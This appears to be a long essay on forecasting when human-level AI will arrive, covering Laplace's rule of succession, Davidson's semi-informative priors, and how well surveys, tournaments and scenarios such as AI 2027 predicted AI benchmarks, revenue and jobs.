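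None of this shows how well people forecast unprecedented inventions. According to a 2020 research agenda also titled *Forecasting AI Progress*, extrapolation works for forecasting technology, but there was no evidence that it works for AI.

### Fusion power and powered flight

People often compare human-level AI with one other invention instead of many. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that someone would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner within twenty years. No fusion power station was running in 1975, and none is running now. In 1901, by contrast, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, as he admitted in a 1908 speech. The brothers flew in December 1903, two months after *The New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

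If the test is a working fusion power station, Bhabha predicted twenty years and it has already taken more than 71. Scaling the time left until 2030 by the same ratio would move a forecast of 2030 to after early 2041, while adding the number of years he was off by would move it to after 2081. Wright predicted fifty years and needed two. Applying his ratio would shrink the four years to 2030 to about two months, while subtracting the 48 years by which he was too pessimistic would give 1982, which has already passed.

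There are reasons to choose either comparison. Fusion researchers, like AI researchers, have worked for some seventy years on a problem that turned out to be harder than they expected. Wright's mistake shows that even someone about to succeed may not know how close he is. But both cases are famous because the errors were so large, so they are not a random sample of inventions. Muehlhauser points out that people tend to list forecasts that look prescient if they think long-range forecasting works, and failures if they think it doesn't.

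A larger class would reduce this problem but not remove it. Kahneman and Tversky say that the broadest class usually gives the best estimate of how outcomes vary, but its members may be too different for a meaningful comparison. A class of all inventions would include both better batteries and fusion, while a class of inventions that match the human mind would have no finished members. A forecaster who chooses a class between these has to judge whether AI in 2026 is more like fusion in 1955 or flight in 1901, which requires already having a view about how close human-level AI is.

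## What seventy years without human-level AI imply

A forecaster who can't decide whether AI is more like fusion or flight can ignore both comparisons and count the years in which researchers have tried and failed. If the effort began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, it will have lasted seventy years by the end of 2026. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn such a count into a probability. He used his method to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

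### Laplace's rule

Suppose that every year there is the same chance, *p*, that someone builds human-level AI, but nobody knows what *p* is. Laplace started by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), and the average chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years also fail, given that *n* years already have:

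(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1 + *m*)

For a single further year this is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance of success next year is 1/(*n* + 2). After seventy failures, that is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent. The rule gives a 25 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2050 and a 50 percent chance by 2097, 71 years ahead. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, summarizes the rule as a prediction that whatever has gone on for some number of years will go on for about as long again.

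### Why the tail is fat

An event's hazard rate is the chance that it happens in the next year, given that it has not happened so far. Under Laplace's rule, the hazard rate for the coming year is 1/72, but nobody knows the true value of *p*. The table compares this with a case where *p* is known to be exactly 1/72.

| Further years | Still no human-level AI, *p* unknown | Still no human-level AI, *p* known to be 1/72 |
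|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 87% |
| 50 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 42% | 25% |
| 200 | 26% | 6% |
| 500 | 12% | 0.1% |

The two columns nearly agree for the first decade, but after five centuries they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The chance of still waiting shrinks exponentially when *p* is known, but eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1/*m* when *p* is unknown. This slower decline makes the tail fat in the strict sense and the average wait infinite.

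The difference arises because a long run of failures is evidence that *p* is low. Suppose someone in 1956 thought it equally likely that AI was easy, with a 5 percent chance of success each year, or hard, with a 0.2 percent chance. The chance of seventy failures in a row would be 3 percent if AI was easy and 87 percent if it was hard. By the end of 2026, this person should be 97 percent sure that AI is hard. Someone who knew *p* from the start would learn nothing from the failures and would give the same chance for 2027 as for 1957. Under Laplace's rule, another century of failures would lower the yearly chance of success from 1/72 to 1/172.

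This tail does not depend on the errors of past forecasters, and would be just as fat if nobody had ever predicted when human-level AI would arrive.

### What is wrong with Laplace's rule

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AI in his 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted 64 failures up to 2020 and got a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, which he considered too high.

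He objected mainly to the starting assumption. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never go that well. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, and gets a 50 percent chance that it would collapse within a year.

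In a discussion of Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that the Dartmouth participants had been "gloriously optimistic". Davidson agreed that this was some reason to start with a high chance, but not one as high as 50 percent. Even in his list of some of the best examples of rapid technological progress, the average milestone took more than fifty years, and the list omitted the many projects that failed.

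Another problem is that the answer depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without seeing an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single failure and gets a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly failures and gets 48 percent. Sevilla and Erdil remove the discrepancy by dividing time into ever smaller pieces. If an event has not happened in *T* years, the chance that it does not happen in the next *t* years becomes 1/(1 + *t*/*T*).

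For AI, this hardly changes the result. With *T* at 70 years, the chance of arrival by the end of 2050 is still about 25 percent, and the point at which the chance reaches 50 percent moves from 71 years ahead to 70. Davidson noted that the choice of unit stops mattering only once so much time has passed that someone using Laplace's rule would strongly expect AGI to exist already. Someone using the rule at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 98.6 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026.

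Sevilla and Erdil's derivation also shows how much the answer depends on an assumption. They wanted a starting point that favored no timescale, whether days or millennia. But when no successes have been observed, that starting point implies that the event will never happen, which they call absurd. They avoid this by adding one imaginary success to the record, and they warn that the resulting formula will be too optimistic when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait. The halfway point of seventy years therefore comes partly from that imaginary success.

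### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes in advance.

- **First-trial probability.** This is the chance of success on the first attempt, which is one half under Laplace's rule.
- **Virtual successes.** This number controls how quickly failures lower the chance of success. If the chance starts at 1/100, fifty failures reduce it to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson preferred between a half and one.
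- **Start date.** Failures before this date don't count. Davidson mainly used 1956, but also tried 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have.
- **Definition of a trial.** A trial can be a calendar year, or some amount of research or computing.

The number of virtual successes also affects how likely a very late arrival is. Far into the future, the chance that human-level AI still hasn't arrived shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* with one virtual success, but only in proportion to 1/√*m* with half of one. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* argues that Laplace gave very small chances of success too little weight, because many processes rarely succeed. Using fewer virtual successes is one way to give those chances more weight.

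With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, the chance of success next year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of no success in the next *m* years is (*N* − 1 + *n*)/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*). Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again.

Davidson estimated *N* from four reference classes. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for fields that had failed, he suggested 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. The data were best for notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, but he doubted that proving a conjecture was much like building AGI. The other two classes, transformative technologies of the past and technologies that researchers were trying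 to build in 2020, suggested upper limits of 1/130 and 1/100. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

The table recalculates the results for the end of 2026, with calendar years as trials.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 2027 | Chance by end of 2050 | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 25% | 71 years ahead |
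| 1/50 | 1/120 | 17% | 119 years ahead |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 12% | 169 years ahead |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 6% | 369 years ahead |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 2% | 1,069 years ahead |

With Davidson's preferred starting estimate, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/370, so most of the pessimism was already in the estimate for 1956. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't arrive soon. Someone who uses this method and thinks AGI very unlikely in the next few decades must start by expecting it to take centuries.

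Another of Davidson's examples shows that a higher first-trial probability can lead to a more pessimistic forecast. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20 percent chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise used Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success likely if AGI is possible, so seventy years of failure would leave this person about 95 percent sure that AGI was impossible, with a 1.3 percent chance of it by the end of 2050. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead, the chance that AGI was impossible would have risen only to 30 percent, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2050 would be nearly 9 percent.

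The start date matters less than it might seem. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised Davidson's estimate for 2036 from 9 to 12 percent. Starting in 5000 BC lowered it to 0.2 percent, but only if an ancient year counts as much as a modern one. When he instead weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the estimate was 4 to 5 percent.

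Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. His 6 percent probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore only a starting point. If the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were right to give a 50 percent chance by 2047, and Davidson's starting point is reasonable, evidence about AI itself has to account for most of the difference between the two figures.

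### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort in a fast-growing field, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years of work AI researchers had done. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, while the effective number of researchers in the United States across all fields grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014. On this definition, AI was getting more than twice as many trials a year as a typical field.

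His third measure counted each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. He used percentages because he did not know within several factors of ten how much would be needed. His estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, made in 2021, were:

| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
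| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The computation estimates depend heavily on spending. Davidson measured growth from what a dollar could buy in 1956 to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Over those 64 years, the largest amount of computation grew by nearly eighteen factors of ten, about eleven from falling prices and nearly seven from higher spending. He expected prices to fall by another two factors of ten by 2036. If spending on the largest system reached $100 million, the sixteen years to 2036 would contain about as many trials as twelve past years. If it reached $100 billion, they would contain about as many as 23 past years. With his central assumptions about the other inputs, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7 percent at $100 million and 13 percent at $100 billion.

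Davidson called $100 million conservative. Spending on the largest systems had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, and at that rate it would have passed $100 million within three years of GPT-3. His central figure of 15 percent is higher than either of these results partly because he gave half the weight to methods that include few past failures, since they start counting only once brain-scale computation had become affordable.

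Faster growth makes a late arrival less likely, but only while the growth continues. The next table uses Sevilla and Erdil's formula, with one unit of trials equal to the average number per year since 1956.

| Growth of computation from 2027 | Still no AGI after 10 years | Still no AGI after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the past average | 88% | 41% |
| Three times as fast throughout | 70% | 19% |
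| Three times as fast for ten years, then half as fast | 70% | 48% |

In the last row, the burst of growth makes arrival within ten years more than twice as likely, but the later slowdown leaves a larger chance of waiting over a century than steady growth does. Growth could follow this pattern in practice because spending on computation can't outgrow the world economy for long. Davidson's own projection to 2100 assumed that spending would stop rising after 2036. Combining all his methods, he gave AGI an 8 percent chance by 2036 but only a 20 percent chance by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of his report, puts the figure for 2050 at about 11 percent. Some people go further than saying that each year now contains more trials, and think the recent growth makes the old record irrelevant.

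A known upper limit on what AGI requires can also make the tail thin. Davidson considered a case in which AGI would very probably arrive by the time developers used as much computation as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated at 10^41 operations. He spread an 80 percent chance evenly over the twenty factors of ten below that limit and kept 20 percent for anything beyond it. Each factor of ten that passes without AGI then raises the chance that the next one produces it, from 4 percent for the first to 17 percent for the last. Under Laplace's rule, each failure lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The fat tail therefore depends on not knowing a point by which the effort should have succeeded.

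### Whether there is a first trial

Readers of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on LessWrong debated whether this kind of model makes sense. One objected that nobody can identify a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone give it a probability that is informative about later ones. On this view, the first attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of success. For example, thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. The chance rises as people learn what the invention requires, until success becomes nearly inevitable.

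Another reader replied that Thomas Edison had found a good filament by trying thousands of materials. He would have succeeded sooner if he had tried carbonized cotton thread sooner, so each attempt was rather like a lottery ticket. The critic answered that Edison's search may have been a lottery, but it came late in the history of the light bulb, which as a whole was not one. Humphry Davy had made a short-lived electric light early in the nineteenth century, and an inventor had received the first patent for an incandescent bulb about forty years before Edison's work.

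The critic is right that a constant yearly chance from 1956 onward is unrealistic, since AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1997. But Davidson also tested models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. In these, the yearly chance started very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. When he chose the inputs so that both kinds of model gave the same chance of AGI within a century, they agreed to within a factor of two after a few decades. They agreed because he assumed no knowledge of how many steps were left, and after several decades there might be only one.

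This is a good defense of the method for someone who has no idea how many steps remain. But someone watching Edison's predecessors could see that bulbs were lasting longer and getting cheaper, and would have been foolish to ignore this and just count the years since Davy. If we can similarly measure progress toward human-level AI, those measurements should outweigh the number of years without it.

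### Counting the same years twice

Every failed forecast of human-level AI failed because its date passed without human-level AI. Anyone who knows that seventy years of work have not produced it therefore already knows that Good's date of 1978, Simon's of 1980 and Minsky's of the mid-1990s were wrong. Given those seventy years, the forecasts must have failed whether AI is easy or hard, so their failure can't be further evidence that it is hard.

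Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice when they combine corrections. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives within 71 years. The wait has already been four times as long as Good predicted in 1962, so a cautious forecaster might multiply 71 by four and get 284 years. But both numbers are large because researchers have failed for seventy years.

Sempere raised a subtler version of the problem. Davidson started with a low chance because AGI seemed "highly ambitious", but it may seem so only because 65 years of work had not produced it. Davidson replied that it would have been fair to call AGI highly ambitious in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labor, and that he had struggled to find reference classes that supported a starting chance above 1/50. But he admitted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, which would make it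 too low.

Suppose a fair starting chance in 1956 was 1/100, which seventy failures reduce to 1/170. A forecaster who already has the failures in mind might choose 1/170 as the starting chance, then count the failures again and get 1/240. This double counting lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2050 from 12 percent to 9 percent. Under Laplace's rule, it would lower the chance from 25 percent to about 15 percent.

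The old forecasts provide some information beyond the years without human-level AI. When Simon and Good made them, they were evidence that experts expected human-level AI soon, which was a reason to start with a higher probability than the reference classes suggest. Their failure weakens that reason, which moves the estimate back toward the base rate but doesn't by itself push it below that rate.

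The failed forecasts are also evidence about how far to trust forecasters. Suppose someone thought the early forecasters were equally likely to know something useful or nothing. Suppose also that AGI had an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2026 if they knew something useful. If they knew nothing, Davidson's starting chance of 1/300 per year gives a 19 percent chance by then. After seventy years without AGI, the probability that they knew something useful falls from 50 to about 20 percent. If the forecasters knew nothing, those years also lower the yearly chance of AGI from 1/300 to 1/370. A single calculation produces both changes, so it doesn't count the years twice. How much less to trust today's forecasters depends on how closely they resemble the earlier ones.

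The forecasts can also show whether people learned from failure. Someone following Laplace's rule would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years at the end of 1960, within 25 years at the end of 1980 and within 45 years at the end of 2000. A forecaster who said "twenty years" each time would have been treating *p* as known exactly, with no need to revise it after years without human-level AI. The early record is too thin to show whether forecasters as a group did this.

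Forecasts of narrower achievements, such as a computer beating the world chess champion, avoid the double-counting problem because nobody could infer when those achievements would happen from seventy years without human-level AI.

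## Forecasts of AI progress that can already be checked

Since deep learning took off around 2012, people have forecast many achievements short of human-level AI, and a good number of those forecasts can now be checked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey of AI researchers, argued that its near-term questions would eventually show how reliable the experts were. So far, forecasts of progress on tests have more often been too late than too early. But the forecasts cover few separate events, and some of the best-known assessments of their accuracy could hardly have had a different result.

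### Milestones in the surveys of AI researchers

The 2016 survey asked 352 researchers when AI would have a 50 percent chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high school history essay or winning the World Series of Poker. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander, compared the median answers with what had happened by 2023. He counted six milestones that AI reached earlier than expected and six that it reached late or had yet to reach. The dates he lists put eight in the second group, though AI reached three of those no more than a year late. The respondents had also given dates for a 10 and a 90 percent chance. Only one milestone fell outside that range, because AI had not beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds by the 90 percent date.

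According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI advanced more slowly than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

The researchers were probably a little more cautious than the even split suggests. Their median date for 15 of the 32 milestones was 2026, so in 2023 AI could have reached those early but could not yet be late. If the dates were about right, AI should reach seven or eight of the 15 by the end of 2026. It had already reached six, which were all of the early milestones, with more than three years to go.

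The 2022 survey put the same questions to a mostly new group, whose forecasts were much worse. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast date. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of happening so soon.

Some respondents gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. The program Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027. AI could write simple sorting programs and group unfamiliar objects into classes by 2021, but the median answer for both was 2025. The organizers had kept these questions so that the two surveys would match.

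Respondents may have assumed that a question about something AI had already done must be about something harder. Alexander tested this explanation on five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. AI had not yet reached them when respondents answered, so there was no reason to misread the questions in this way. Respondents still expected the milestones to take between four and ten years, so confusion about the questions can't explain the whole error.

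Alexander suspects that researchers give easy-sounding tasks a few years, medium ones five to ten and hard ones about fifty, whatever year it is. If they had all kept the same horizons, their dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The median movement was three years. Alexander compares the habit to Platt's Law, named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always put human-level AI about thirty years away. The habit made their dates for these milestones too late, because progress sped up and the horizons didn't shrink enough.

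The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so by 2023 no milestone could have been late. The count of nine early milestones and no late ones is therefore weaker evidence that the forecasts were too cautious than it seems. The 10 percent dates provide a better test. If they were accurate, AI would reach about three of the 32 milestones before them. It reached eight, which is still a clear failure. However, a single product accounted for five of the nine early milestones, and people had to judge whether some results, such as ChatGPT's answers to open-ended questions, were good enough to count.

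### Scores on benchmarks

Forecasts of benchmark scores leave less room for dispute, because a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an objective score. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which forecasters at the company Hypermind predicted the best scores AI would achieve by June 2022. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, they expected the best score to rise from 44 to 57 percent, and it reached 68. On MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics competitions, they expected 12.7 percent, and many thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best model scored 50 percent.

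Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters, but he learned from the result. His forecast for mid-2023 was slightly too optimistic about MATH, where the true score fell at his 41st percentile, and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU, where it fell at his 66th. The Hypermind forecasters were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Sarma and colleagues report that these forecasters underestimated progress again in the second year.

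A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
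|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the reading result nearly even odds, so they can't have found it very surprising. The Olympiad result surprised both groups.

Participants in the same tournament expected too much of climate technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. FRI says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

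In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts and superforecasters about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

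This apparent error of five years comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. Four models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14 percent corresponds to about two problems, so it was too low by about three. That is a real underestimate, but on such a small set, solving a few more problems changes the score a lot.

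In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel to predict a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for various software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was still below the experts' median, but nearly eight months of the year remained.

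The experts may have extended an old trend. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that these task lengths doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. At one doubling every seven months, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is the median expert's answer. The researcher already thought their own forecasts of software ability from the previous month were much too conservative.

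Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to FRI's panel, gives a similar explanation for his own errors in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts lay halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a similar number of points each year, although a jump from 10 to 20 percent can be as easy as one from 2 to 4. He predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

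The largest errors may have been in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though formal validation could take years. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI agents had settled more than a dozen smaller open questions by mid-2026, and formal proof-checking software had verified the results. Its author had made a forecast about AI writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, but could not say whether these results met it. Several people doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough.

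### Contests with no overall lean

A tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from the forecasting website Metaculus gives a more mixed picture than the results above, which all suggest that people expect too little of AI. Its 111 questions were about events between six months and more than six years ahead, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each true value fell within the range that forecasters had predicted. If the forecasts were unbiased, the true values would be spread evenly across these ranges. Prieto found no evidence of bias across all the questions combined, but forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies,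 though chance could explain this.

The errors may have cancelled out only because of the mix of questions the organizers chose. Prieto doubts that some of the measures are very informative about AI. Several questions, for instance, concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The benchmark questions are more relevant to what AI can do, and the forecasters were too pessimistic on those.

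The forecasters' ranges did not allow enough for slow progress. When progress fell short of their median forecast, the true value was more likely to be below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. With accurate ranges, it would have been below the 10th percentile in only one in five of these cases. This is a reason to widen a forecast, though the tournament as a whole gives no reason to move one later. Forecasts made less than a year ahead were about as accurate as those made around two years ahead.

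Results on other Metaculus questions are similar. Prieto mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, and he found no bias in an earlier set of 34. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average squared error of 0.146 for a contest that ran through 2019, against 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. These forecasts were informative, though less so than forecasts on other subjects. Alexander cites a comparison in which Metaculus beat Laplace's rule on 56 AI questions, but by about 30 percent less than on all its questions together.

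The results were also mixed for 421 people who answered a survey around the end of 2024 about the coming year. The organizers recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

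| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
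| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too optimistic on one and too pessimistic on two. Some of them guessed low on Cybench because they thought companies would not want to publish high hacking scores. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with biological and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did.

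Only one of the five benchmark scores fell short of the median forecast by people who expect human-level AI within a few years.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding in 2027 and then far surpasses people within the year. They assessed its first months themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and concluded that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most predictions without numbers were on schedule. Todd later gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, citing Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

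These percentages depend on several choices, including how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category to stop those seven from dominating, which gave 65 percent. A plain average over all 15 gives 75 percent.

They also had to choose which measurements to accept. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025. The forecasters credit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with 74.5 percent, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, credits the same model with 80 percent in August, a gain about three fifths as large as predicted, and a newer model with 82 percent at the end of September. The review judges the scenario's August predictions remarkably close.

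Progress on METR's task lengths was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model and 0.66 times as fast as in a graph they had shared, which contained an error. The lower figure seems the fairer grade, because readers saw the graph. By contrast, the worst score, for how much AI speeds up software research, understates the rate of progress. One of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that they had mainly lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the period, and had changed their view of its growth much less.

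*AI 2027* was too early on most of its numbers, but this is weak evidence that its authors' median forecasts were too early. Todd notes that the scenario described the course they considered most likely, and that their medians were later. They should therefore have expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted human-level AI by 2027. A reader's grading of the essay, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), was also mixed. It rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

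### Jobs, revenue and everyday use

Forecasts about what AI will do in the economy have a worse reputation than forecasts about tests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions, of which five had come due by August 2026. One came true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site marks four as missed:

- The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.
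- Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025.
- OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

All four predictions were too early, and three of them are about work. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and people who want attention have little reason to predict slow change. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Altman's prediction about agents was fairly similar to the AI Futures Project's prediction that coding agents would begin to transform programming in 2025. The project gave itself credit for that prediction, citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding tool.

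Hinton's radiology prediction combines a claim about technology with a claim about jobs, and one could be more accurate than the other. Software might read certain scans as well as a radiologist while hospitals keep hiring radiologists, who also do other work. If that happened, Hinton would have been too early about jobs but less wrong about the technology.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, provides a less selective record. It makes about ten predictions for the following year and later grades them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A prediction that something will happen within a year can fail only by being too early, so these grades can't show when the writers were too cautious to predict something that did happen.

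Revenue is the main exception to the idea that people expect AI to enter the economy too soon. The 421 forecasters were unusually bullish but still underestimated it by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Many would have guessed too low even with a correct one, because they expected revenue to double or triple during 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that it grew about 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue.

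Forecasters continued to underestimate AI revenue in 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted revenue of only $38 billion for the leading company in September, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The panel had also expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

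Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly. Developments they predicted in six months typically took six to eighteen. Their error was much smaller than Hinton's, but a wait two or three times as long as predicted is proportionally similar to some of the early forecasters' errors.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger case that AI is less useful than test results suggest. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that extend METR's results put this length 33 to 41 times higher, and the original *AI 2027* scenario put it more than 100 times higher. He also finds that between June and October 2026, the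 length of the real tasks grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Naam allows for this but points out that a tenfold difference is not enough to explain the gap. Employees also choose which tasks to hand to AI, so their success rate reflects those choices as well as the models' ability. Naam's figures show that someone can predict a benchmark score correctly and still be badly wrong about what it means for work, which matters more for human-level AI than the score itself. They don't show that the forecasts of the scores were wrong.

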